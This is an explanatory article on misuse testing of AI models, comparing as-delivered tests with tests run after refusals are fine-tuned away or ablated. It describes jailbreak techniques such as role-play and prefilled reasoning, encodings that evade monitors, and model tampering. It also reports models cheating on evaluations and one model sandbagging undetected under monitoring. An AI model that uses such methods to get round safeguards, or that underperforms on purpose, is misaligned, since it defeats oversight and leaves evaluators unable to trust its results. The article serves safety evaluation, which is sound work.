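# Testing AI Models for Misuse: As Delivered and After Malicious Fine-Tuning

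## What the two tests ask

Misuse testing measures how far an AI model could help a person do serious harm, such as producing a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. Developers test their models before release, and government institutes and independent groups run their own tests. An as-delivered test examines what the model will do in the form users receive, including its safeguards. In an adaptation test, the evaluator first modifies the model the way an attacker might, then examines what the modified version can do. The same model can look harmless in an as-delivered test and dangerous in an adaptation test, and both results can be correct.

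### Weights and safeguards

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns input text into output text. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) compares the weights to the knobs and dials of a machine. Training sets the weights, and fine-tuning adjusts them by training the finished model further on new data or tasks, usually at a small fraction of the original training cost.

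Users of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, can reach it only through the developer's service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own hardware and change them. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos likens such a model to a helper that you take home and do whatever you want with. People often call these models "open source", which is slightly inaccurate. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that most of these releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. They also note that a developer can release a closed model's weights later, but nobody can recall copies that have already been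 downloaded.

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by showing it which requests to decline and rewarding it for declining them. The resulting behaviour is stored in the model's weights. Developers can also add filters, which are programs outside the model that read each request and answer and block the dangerous ones. A company that runs its own service can also monitor accounts and ban people who abuse them. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks are elaborate, but WXXI News reports that posing the request as a poem can be enough.

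A user who downloads a model can run it without any safeguards that sit outside its weights. Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have all published filter models to go with their open-weight models, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a user who holds the weights can trivially disable such a filter. Monitoring and bans do not apply either, because the user does not access the model through a company. An as-delivered test of a closed model can therefore cover a whole service with several layers of defence. For an open-weight model, the only layer that a user cannot simply leave off is the trained refusal, and fine-tuning can remove that too.

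### Compliance and ability

Suppose an evaluator gives a model a hundred dangerous tasks and the model completes five. For each of the other ninety-five, the model may have declined, or it may have tried and got the task wrong. A single misuse score counts both outcomes the same way.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of its open-weight model gpt-oss, reports that the released model scored zero on a set of long-form questions about making biological threats. The zero was due entirely to refusals, so it was not a measure of the model's biological knowledge.

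*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes models by whether they have dangerous abilities and whether they reliably refuse dangerous requests. A model gets a low as-delivered score if it is able but refuses, unable and refuses, or unable and complies. It scores high only if it is both able and compliant. A person typing requests into the finished product would get little dangerous help from any of the three low-scoring models. If somebody removes the refusals, however, the first can provide that help, while the other two still lack the ability.

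The evaluator can separate the causes by running the same set of dangerous tasks on three versions of the model and recording the share of tasks each version completes. The values below are invented for illustration.

| Score | Version of the model | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| D | As delivered, with its safeguards in place | 5% |
| R | With its refusals removed | 40% |
| M | With its refusals removed and dangerous skills trained | 50% |

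The difference R − D, here 35 percentage points, is the safety gap, which measures how much ability the safeguards were holding back. The term comes from *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025). *The Safety Gap Toolkit* compares how much accurate, usable help with harmful requests a model gives in its release form and after its safeguards are removed. The difference M − R, here 10 points, is the gain from training, which measures what an attacker adds by teaching the model something it could not do before. In the invented case, removing refusals accounts for 35 of the 45 points between D and M, so most of the danger was already in the model. Another model might have few refusals to remove and gain much more from training.

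The example also shows why an evaluator cannot use D alone to distinguish an unable model from an unwilling one. Assume that the invented model is equally likely to refuse tasks it can do and tasks it can't. With its ability of 40%, it has a D of 5% if it complies with one request in eight (12.5% of 40%). A model that attempts every task and gets 5% of them right has the same D. The evaluator can distinguish the two only by measuring R, which is 40% for the refusing model and 5% for the incompetent one.

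R has its own limitation, because it doesn't measure what the model could learn. A model may do badly at a task only because its training didn't cover the material, and an attacker with suitable data could then train it on that material. Tse and colleagues therefore want evaluators to assess an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could get from it through fine-tuning, rather than by what it does as released. This supports measuring M, at least where the attacker has the means to do the training.

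The subtractions mean little unless the three runs use the same tasks, tools, number of attempts and grading. If the evaluator gives only the trained version a web browser, M − R includes the effect of the browser as well as the training.

The version that yields R can also be hard to build. Developers often train a model to be useful and to refuse in the same stage, so there may be no snapshot from before the safety training, despite the common name "pre-mitigation model", which Bowen and colleagues use. If there is none, the developer has to make a model without refusals specially for the test. This "helpful-only" version should be about as capable as the delivered model on ordinary questions. If removing the refusals damages the model, R comes out too low and the safety gap looks smaller than it is.

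Measuring compliance and ability on the same questions is harder than the definitions suggest. It would take a set of realistic dangerous requests with answers that experts have checked, and Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such set and thought that publishing one could itself be a serious security risk. So they measure the two things apart and multiply:

effective dangerous capability ≈ compliance rate × accuracy

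The compliance test consists of 1,111 openly harmful questions on biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber attacks, written for the study without answers. A second model judges whether each response complies. The accuracy test uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about related but harmless knowledge, which models rarely refuse. Even if a model would refuse, the evaluator can see which of the four answer letters it rates as most probable, so a refusal does not count as ignorance.

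The product is a workable estimate with obvious weaknesses. Dombrowski and colleagues concede that it is too high if a model does worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless stand-ins. Guessing at random among four options also gets about a quarter right, so a fully compliant model with no relevant knowledge would still score around 0.25. The change in the score after the evaluator removes the safeguards is more informative than its absolute level.

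### Where use ends and modification begins

An evaluator is testing a model as delivered if its weights haven't been changed. Prompts, tools and repeated attempts don't change the weights, so an evaluator who jailbreaks the model, connects it to a search engine, or submits the same request forty times and keeps the best answer is still testing it as delivered. Fine-tuning the model or editing its weights directly produces a modified model.

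D therefore depends on elicitation, the effort that goes into getting the model's best performance on the task. An evaluator who tries each request once and accepts any refusal will record a lower D than one who spends a week on jailbreaks, even though both tested the model as delivered.

Manipulating a model's internal states lies somewhere between using the model and modifying it. As a model runs, each layer computes intermediate numbers and passes them to the next. Someone with access to the running model can alter those numbers along the way. This leaves the weights file unchanged, but the model behaves differently for as long as the interference lasts. Dombrowski and colleagues list this as a separate way past the safeguards, alongside prompts and weight changes. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, group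 it with weight changes under the name "model tampering", and Tse and colleagues also group the two together.

Grouping changes to a model's internal states with changes to its weights seems right for most purposes, because both depend on the same access. A customer of a closed service can only send prompts, whereas someone who has downloaded the weights can also make either kind of change. The two techniques also overlap. In refusal ablation, which hobbyists call "abliteration", someone identifies the pattern in the internal states that accompanies refusal and cancels it, either each time the model runs or permanently by editing the weights.

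Che and colleagues point out that testing a model with prompts alone gives only a lower bound on its worst behaviour. Nobody can try every prompt, since even strings of twenty tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) far outnumber the particles in the known universe. A low D after extensive jailbreaking is good evidence that jailbreaks are hard to find, but it cannot show that none exist.

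That limit makes R useful for closed models too, even though their users cannot access the weights. A perfect jailbreak would get a model to do everything it is able to do, so R gives a rough ceiling on what jailbreakers could achieve. Wallace and colleagues use a refusal-removed version of OpenAI's closed model o3 for this purpose. The ceiling is only rough because R also depends on elicitation, and an attacker may think of a better prompt or tool than the evaluator did. Bowen and colleagues mention more direct reasons for concern: thieves might steal the weights, and some developers offer services that let customers fine-tune closed models.

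### Why evaluators began to modify the models they test

For several years, developers who published weights tested their models much as they would have tested a closed product. According to Wallace and colleagues, developers estimated the possible harm from releases such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues say the "key flaw" of these evaluations is that they study the released version, although a determined attacker can fine-tune it. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, Alibaba's report on Qwen-2.5 gave low compliance rates for questions about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy, with no sign that anyone had tried to remove the safeguards first. Meta said it had checked Llama 3.1 for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and had found no meaningful uplift, but Bowen and colleagues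 could not determine whether this referred to the model with or without its safeguards.

A refusal rate is useful for assessing people who run the model as delivered, but it has little bearing on anyone who uses an altered version, and altered versions are now easy to find. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (Irish Times, 2026), a report by the Financial Times, describes how Financial Times journalists used a free program to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, with no specialist hardware. The program's creator told them that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, WXXI News counted over 6,000 models with ablated refusals in May 2026, against about 600 in 2024, and CBS News has since put the number of search results for "abliterated"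 above 8,000. Many of these uploads will be copies or variants of the same few base models, and plenty will be too weak to help with anything serious. Still, an attacker may not have to modify a model, because someone else has already posted an altered one.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* fairly points out that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and says the main concern is highly motivated malicious actors. The point about skill is weaker, at least for R, because users can download a ready-made model that no longer refuses. Training a model in dangerous skills, as M requires, is still much harder than downloading one.

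Developers have been slow to report tests of modified models. Casper and colleagues surveyed the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models or model families, each from a different organisation, released from January to October 2025. Six described at least briefly how the developer had selected training data for safety. Only gpt-oss came with a report on what happened when evaluators tampered with the model. Casper and colleagues caution that developers may have run such tests without reporting them, and the survey does not cover what developers have done since October 2025.

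## Testing a model as it is delivered

To test a model as it is delivered, the evaluator first chooses a harm, such as growing a virus or breaking into a company's network, and decides how much the person attempting it already knows. A student with no laboratory training will probably type plain questions and give up after a few refusals, while a professional hacker will give the model software and tools and rephrase whatever it declines. The evaluator then writes requests that such a user might make, runs them on the model with its real safeguards, and grades the answers. Next, an expert tries jailbreaks on the same requests, and the evaluator records how often they worked and how much effort they took.

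### Writing the requests

In the summer of 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran this kind of test on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.AI had released in June. According to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI staff wrote 30 questions on offensive hacking topics such as planning attacks, developing malicious code and evading common defences. Security professionals often need the same skills as attackers, so CAISI gave every question a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose.

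CAISI also gave the model ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. Each task supplies a flawed version of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, along with the patch that repairs the flaw. The model works as an agent, writing and running code for up to 300 turns, and has to build the most powerful attack it can on the unpatched version. The tasks are not framed as openly malicious.

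GLM-5.2 refused most of the questions and none of the tasks. Ten tasks is a small sample, and a model that refused one in five such tasks would still refuse none of the ten about 11% of the time. Even so, the contrast suggests that GLM-5.2's refusals depend more on hostile wording than on the nature of the work. An evaluator who had used only the 30 questions would have judged its safeguards to be good. Attackers have no reason to say what their code is for, so the agent tasks are the better guide to what a competent attacker could get from the model.

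Results on agent tasks also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and feeds the results back to it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks improving the scaffold for its hacking tests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the same model then solved nearly 10 percentage points more of the tasks in a development set. It also reached a 25% success rate while processing only about 13% as much text as before. In 2026 AISI found that raising the cap on how much computing an agent may use also changes its measured ability. A low score may therefore reflect the evaluator's scaffold and computing cap.

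### Grading the answers

A model can agree to help and still give a worthless answer, so CAISI graded each answer in two ways. It used a grading model to judge whether GLM-5.2 had fully complied, and a separate rubric for each question to measure how many of the relevant details the answer contained. The two grades diverged when CAISI added jailbreaks. It tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and kept the most effective one. With GLM-5.2, that jailbreak tended to make the answers less detailed, so someone using it could have got past a refusal but received less detail than a plain question would have produced.

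Counting every compliant answer as a success would overstate the danger and could lead the developer to focus on the wrong jailbreak. In a hypothetical example, jailbreak A gets the model to comply with 80% of requests, but only 10% of those answers are usable, so it produces usable help 8% of the time. Jailbreak B gets the model to comply with only 30% of requests, but 60% of those answers are usable, so it produces usable help 18% of the time. Ranking the two by compliance would make A look like the greater threat, even though B gives an attacker usable help more than twice as often.

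A detailed answer is not necessarily useful, since it can contain all the right terms and still be wrong. CAISI's biology questions measure compliance and detail but not accuracy. AISI goes further when it tests whether models can write laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Its graders score each protocol out of ten, and a score below five means at least one essential component is missing, so the protocol would fail. AISI then checked some of the protocols in a real laboratory. Such checks are slow and expensive, which is presumably why most safeguard tests measure only compliance and detail.

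Hacking tasks are easier to grade, because the attack either reaches its target or doesn't. The security firm Irregular ran two successive versions of Z.AI's model through CyScenarioBench, its own set of simulated multi-stage attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 often completed the reconnaissance or an early break-in but solved none of the challenges. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the successor, GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, refused none of 13 scenarios and completed three at least once each. Both models were willing to attempt the attacks, so the difference between them shows only in whether the attacks worked. Completing a scenario "at least once" is a reasonable standard for a weapon, though a lenient one for a product, because an attacker who runs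 the model privately can keep trying.

Even a correct result can mislead evaluators. Irregular also asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that Irregular's researchers had planted in open-source code. The researchers reviewed the successful runs and found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of them. Remembering the original code can help a model notice what has changed, but it helps little with software the model has never seen. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its own cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators have to read at least some of the transcripts to know what a score means.

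### Jailbreaks and the effort they take

When plain requests fail, an expert looks for a jailbreak. The most valuable kind is a universal jailbreak, which works across many kinds of harmful request to the same model. AISI requires the jailbreak to extract forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. This means that D, the as-delivered score, rises almost to R, the score with refusals removed. AISI has tested the safeguards of the leading companies in cooperation with them and found a universal jailbreak for every system.

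If every system eventually fails, a yes-or-no result cannot separate good safeguards from bad ones, so AISI also measures how long its experts take to break them. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. Breaking the earlier system's safeguards took ten minutes, because the expert could use a publicly known weakness. Breaking the later system's took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak, about 40 times the effort. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, called the improvement in safeguards "a really positive story", as quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

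The comparison covers only two systems, though, and biological misuse is one of the areas that companies defend most heavily. Elsewhere AISI found much less progress. Basic, publicly available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems. Within a single system, AISI often found jailbreaks far more easily for requests outside biology, since some companies add monitoring models that detect only one category of harm. Sometimes the model answered the harmful request without a jailbreak. Open-weight models took about as little time to jailbreak as the poorly defended closed ones.

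AISI attributes most of the differences between developers to how much money and work they put into their defences and to which products they choose to protect. More capable models are not automatically safer. When AISI compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, the test scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

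The Trends Report covers models released up to October 2025, and AISI has not published a second edition. In February 2026, two months after the seven-hour result, AISI published work on an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program can do part of the work, the hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak are a weaker measure of protection.

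Expert hours also measure only how long it takes to discover a jailbreak. AISI is surely right to expect that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a comparable attack, but a novice who finds the finished jailbreak on a forum only has to copy it. The jailbreak keeps working until the company notices and fixes the weakness, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot fix copies of the model that people have already downloaded. Mindgard, a company that helps organisations defend AI systems, spent a week jailbreaking Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, until it produced instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. CBS News reports that Mindgard alerted Moonshot and had no reply. Anyone who later obtains the same prompts would not need to repeat that week of work. The report does not establish whether the instructions would have worked,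 so it is much weaker evidence about Kimi's knowledge of chemistry than about its refusals.

The number of attempts matters too. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Yoshua Bengio chairs, puts the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they have ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, then

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.5, which gives *p* ≈ 0.067.

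An evaluator who tried each attack once would see 93% of them fail and might call the safeguards strong. The true chance of success on the first try could be even lower, because real attempts are not independent: an attacker learns from each failure. The update gives its figure alongside results on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The rate may differ for someone who openly asks about weapons.

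Seven hours of resistance still has some value. AISI points out that the cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly, so dangerous ability will eventually be cheap to obtain somewhere. Strong safeguards on the most capable and popular systems can delay that moment, giving defenders time to prepare. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer".

### The bare model and the whole service

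The evaluator of a closed model has to decide how many of the company's layers of defence to include in the test. Testing the model alone shows how well the developer trained it to refuse, while testing the whole service shows what a customer can get from it.

An evaluator can only find out how well a model's safeguards work together by attacking the complete system. If the model's trained refusals stop 90% of harmful requests and a filter stops 90% of harmful answers, only 1% should get through, provided the two layers fail independently. But an attacker will look for a jailbreak that defeats both at once. AISI points out that a capable model may be able to interpret a language or an encoding that the weaker monitoring model cannot, which would let the attacker converse with the model unobserved. The filter would then add almost no protection against that attack.

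CAISI used both kinds of test in its assessment of GLM-5.2. It tested the safeguards of Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 through the companies' services, with the filters on, as the public gets them. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without using Z.AI's service. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but part of that difference may come from the filters rather than the models' training.

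The comparison fairly measures what a determined user can reach, because anyone with the hardware can do what CAISI did. It is less informative about the many people who use GLM-5.2 through a website. CAISI warns that tests of the model on Z.AI's own service or other companies' services might give different results.

Bans are harder to test than filters because they act on an account over time. Suppose a company's monitoring flags 2% of jailbreak attempts, and the company closes an account at the first flag. An attacker who needs a hundred attempts to find a working jailbreak has a 13% chance of finishing on the same account (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). The ban doesn't change how the model answers the hundredth prompt, but it makes the attack much harder. How much harder depends on how easily the attacker can open another account.

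To measure this, the evaluator would have to behave like a real abuser rather than ask a list of single questions. The evaluator would use ordinary accounts, scatter harmful requests among harmless ones, and record how much help each account obtained before the developer closed it. A cooperating developer may exempt the evaluator's accounts from bans so that testing can continue, but the test then leaves out one of the safeguards that a real attacker would face.

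### How refusals conceal ability

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, evaluated GLM-5.2 in 2026 on offensive hacking and on dual-use biology, which has both medical and harmful applications. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which drew on a TechCrunch report.

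Refusals ended SaferAI's test of Opus 4.7, and scoring each one as a failure would have made the model look worse at hacking than GLM-5.2, which never refused. Results from the versions before and after Opus 4.7 indicate that its ability is at least comparable to GLM-5.2's. AISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, the previous version. CAISI tested Opus 4.8, the next version, with Anthropic's filters off, and it scored 38% on ExploitBench, against 21% for GLM-5.2.

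The as-delivered test also measured GLM-5.2's ability. The model attempted every task, so its failures reflected limited ability rather than refusals, and removing its refusals could have added little. The same test did not establish Opus 4.7's ability.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI said that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." A model's ability helps an attacker only when the model complies, so a model a few months behind the leaders could still be the most useful one to an attacker today.

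The model refused none of SaferAI's tasks, but CAISI found that it refused most questions that were openly malicious. GLM-5.3 showed the same pattern. It refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, even though Z.AI had delayed its release by two weeks for additional safety testing, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In Anthropic's tests, however, the released version refused plainly harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models did.

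Anthropic then changed its approach without changing the weights. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that a deceptive role-play prompt succeeded 64% of the time, and that writing the opening of the model's reasoning for it succeeded 92% of the time. The second method requires a level of control over the model's input that a hosted service can deny its customers, but that anyone running a downloaded copy has.

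Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3 and has been calling for regulation, so it has an interest in the result. CAISI and Irregular do not sell rival models, and their findings agree with Anthropic's, at least on the central point that GLM models refuse requests with hostile wording but help with the underlying work. The evidence on jailbreaks is less consistent. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 moderately robust against public jailbreaks, while Anthropic jailbroke GLM-5.3 fairly easily with prompts it chose itself. Because both the models and the prompts differ, a refusal rate means little unless the evaluator also reports how the requests were worded and which jailbreaks were tried.

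### Ordinary users and blocked work

Only testing the product that people use can show how much a person without special skills can get out of it now. AISI asked non-experts to write protocols for viral recovery, the process of recreating a virus from scratch. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher for those who used frontier models than for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

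Transformer's article describes this as "almost five times more likely", but the 4.7 figure compares odds, not probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been 1 to 9, and 4.7 times those odds corresponds to a success rate of about 34%. That would be a little over three times as likely, which is still a large effect. Going from a feasible protocol to a virus would also take several difficult steps. A study of this kind is evidence about a delivered product only if participants use the model with all its usual safeguards on, so that refusals delay them and limit the help they get as much as they would for a real user.

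Safeguards also hinder people who mean no harm. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, to work out what the agents had done. CBS News reports that the models' guardrails misclassified this reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, and that Hugging Face turned to open-weight models for help. The refusals that stopped SaferAI's benchmark would presumably also have stopped a security professional doing the same tasks for a legitimate reason.

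An evaluator can measure how often a service blocks legitimate requests by sending it harmless requests that resemble the dangerous ones and counting how many it blocks. Small error rates matter because most users are honest. If one security request in 10,000 is malicious and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it blocks about a hundred legitimate requests for every malicious one, even if it catches every malicious one. A company may accept that for questions about pathogens but not for programming. AISI observes that companies can more easily defend areas with few harmless uses, which may help explain why their biological safeguards are ahead of the others.

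An adaptation test cannot show whether refusals and monitoring prevent misuse, because the evaluator has removed the refusals and no monitoring team watches for abuse when the model runs on the evaluator's own machines.

### Misuse that developers have caught

Developers also have records of what their customers did, which outside testers lack. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". According to CBS News, the company banned the accounts, reported them, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. This misuse of the model as delivered confirms that people try to use closed services for serious harm and that monitoring catches some of them.

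A ban shows that the company objected to a user's requests, but not that the user made progress. "Could support" applies both to a user who collected useful laboratory advice and to one who asked alarming questions and received textbook answers. To establish how much Claude contributed, someone would have to grade its answers as an evaluator does and determine what the user could have found without it.

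A developer also cannot count the abuse that its monitoring missed. Ten banned accounts could mean twenty abusers if monitoring catches half of them, or two hundred if it catches one in twenty, and nobody can tell which from the disclosed cases alone. A realistic test of the monitoring could narrow this down. If evaluators ran fifty disguised abusive accounts and the developer caught ten, about 20% would be a reasonable first guess at the detection rate for real abusers, though they may be more careful than the evaluators, or much less so. A rise in reported cases could likewise come from more abuse or from better detection.

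The largest gap concerns people who run open-weight models themselves, where no company monitors them. They may have ordinary reasons, such as cost. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) put the cost of running GLM-5.2 at roughly half that of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. But abusers who switch to running such models disappear from every developer's records, so a company's count of misuse could fall while the total rises.

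## Testing with the safeguards switched off or trained away

In the simplest adaptation test, the evaluator removes the model's refusals without changing its skills, then gives it the same dangerous tasks again. The resulting score is R.

### Getting a model that doesn't refuse

A developer can build a helpful-only version of its own model, but outsiders rarely have access to one. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from the research group FAR.AI, assesses four closed models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FAR.AI had no access to versions without safeguards, so it measured the models' ability using harmless chemistry questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The scores are a fair measure of how much chemistry a model knows, but they don't reliably indicate how well it could guide someone through making a weapon.

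The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send inputs and read outputs, and learn very little about the model. At the highest, they have full access to the model's workings and comprehensive information about it. An evaluator with the weights can remove the model's refusals without the developer's help.

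A developer can also leave the model unchanged and switch off the filters for the evaluator's account. This takes less work than building a helpful-only version but removes fewer safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists trained refusals and safety classifiers as separate layers, so a model can still refuse with the classifiers off. Suppose it refuses a fifth of the tasks and completes half of the rest. It scores 40%, but R would be about 50% if the refused tasks are no harder than the others. An evaluator can treat a filters-off score as R only after checking that the model refused almost none of the tasks.

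An evaluator can remove refusals directly from an open-weight model. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned models on just 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Before fine-tuning, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B complied with almost none of their questions about biological weapons. Afterwards, it complied with 73%. Refusal ablation raised the figure to 98%.

Even harmless training data weakened the refusals. When Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 50 examples with only safe answers, many of them explicit refusals, it complied with 74% of the dangerous questions. Someone who adapts a model for honest work can therefore remove its refusals by accident.

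### When removal damages the model

The evaluator also has to check that removing the safeguards hasn't made the model less capable. For each version of Llama 3.1 8B, Dombrowski and colleagues measured accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions, compliance with dangerous biology requests, and the quality of written answers to 100 trivia questions, as judged by another model.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Biology accuracy | Compliance | Trivia quality |
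|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 73% | 0% | 93% |
| Fine-tuned on 51 harmful examples | 73% | 73% | 70% |
| Refusals ablated | 74% | 98% | 92% |

Fine-tuning left the multiple-choice score unchanged but lowered the quality of the written answers by 23 points. An evaluator who checked only the multiple-choice score would have missed the damage. If performance on dangerous tasks fell by the same proportion, a model with a true R of 40% would score only about 30%. With a D of 5%, the safety gap would appear to be 25 points instead of 35, and an attacker who used a method that avoided this damage would get the full 40%.

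The smallest model in the study, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 0.5B, had a negative safety gap, meaning it scored as less dangerous after fine-tuning on the harmful examples than before. As released, it already complied with 74% of the dangerous biology requests, so it had few refusals to lose. After fine-tuning, it complied with 51%, and its biology accuracy fell from 51% to 45%. Multiplying compliance by accuracy gives 0.38 before fine-tuning and 0.23 after. Read literally, this would mean that the safeguards had made the model more dangerous.

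A good check uses harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. If the misuse test involves writing laboratory protocols, the evaluator should compare how well both versions write ordinary ones. If it involves an agent breaking into a network, long programming tasks would be a better comparison than trivia. When the refusal-removed version does clearly worse on the harmless tasks, the evaluator can try another removal method or report R as a minimum.

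The evaluator should also look for refusals that remain after the safeguards are removed. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's account of such a check. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts at random from its dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6. They came from the final model, a helpful-only snapshot and two partly trained snapshots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. This check depends on the signs being visible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors.

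### How the gap changes with model size

Tse and colleagues advise developers to estimate the safety gap before training a model, arguing that the gap widens as models get larger. Their evidence is the study by Dombrowski and colleagues, which covers a range of sizes in two model families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Sizes are given in billions of weights (B). The table shows the published accuracy rate for biology multiplied by the published compliance rate, before and after fine-tuning on the 51 harmful examples. The gaps are calculated from the unrounded products.

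| Model | As released | Refusals removed | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3B | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 8B | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 70B | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 405B | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

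The gap in the Llama family doubles from the smallest model to the largest, with a dip at 70B because that model already complied with 18% of the requests as released. Some of the growth comes from the removal method, which worked better on the largest model than on the smallest. After the same fine-tuning, the 1B model complied with 58% of requests and the 405B model with 80%. If both had complied with every request, the gap would have grown by about half, from 0.56 to 0.82.

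In the Qwen family, more than half of the gap's growth from 1.5B to 72B comes from better refusals in the released models. The 1.5B release complied with 75% of the dangerous requests and the 72B release with 21%. A developer can therefore widen the gap by training a model to refuse more, without making it more useful to an attacker. An evaluator who wants to compare how dangerous two models would be without safeguards should use their R scores.

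The Llama figures also show why a developer shouldn't rely on as-delivered tests to track its models across generations. The released versions score close to zero at nearly every size, because refusals improve along with ability. With refusals removed, the largest model scores twice as high as the smallest.

It is uncertain how far the pattern extends. Dombrowski and colleagues say they would need to test more model families to generalise. All their models date from 2024, and none had safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning. The 405B model was too large for their standard method, so they trained a compressed copy with a different set-up, and they never managed to make a good refusal-ablated version of it. Multiple-choice knowledge tests are also weak evidence of whether a model can carry out a long attack, which is now a central question in hacking tests.

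### Kimi K3 and the leading American models

In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a newer model from Moonshot AI. They disabled the system-level safeguards on the closed American models to reduce refusals, but ran K3 as delivered (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the tasks.

The institutes used all 41 ExploitBench tasks. The benchmark gives partial credit. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, it grades 16 abilities, from reaching the flawed code to arbitrary code execution, which gives an attacker control of the target. A second test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

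| Test | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| ExploitBench tasks with arbitrary code execution | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average steps completed in the network attack | 28.5 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 |

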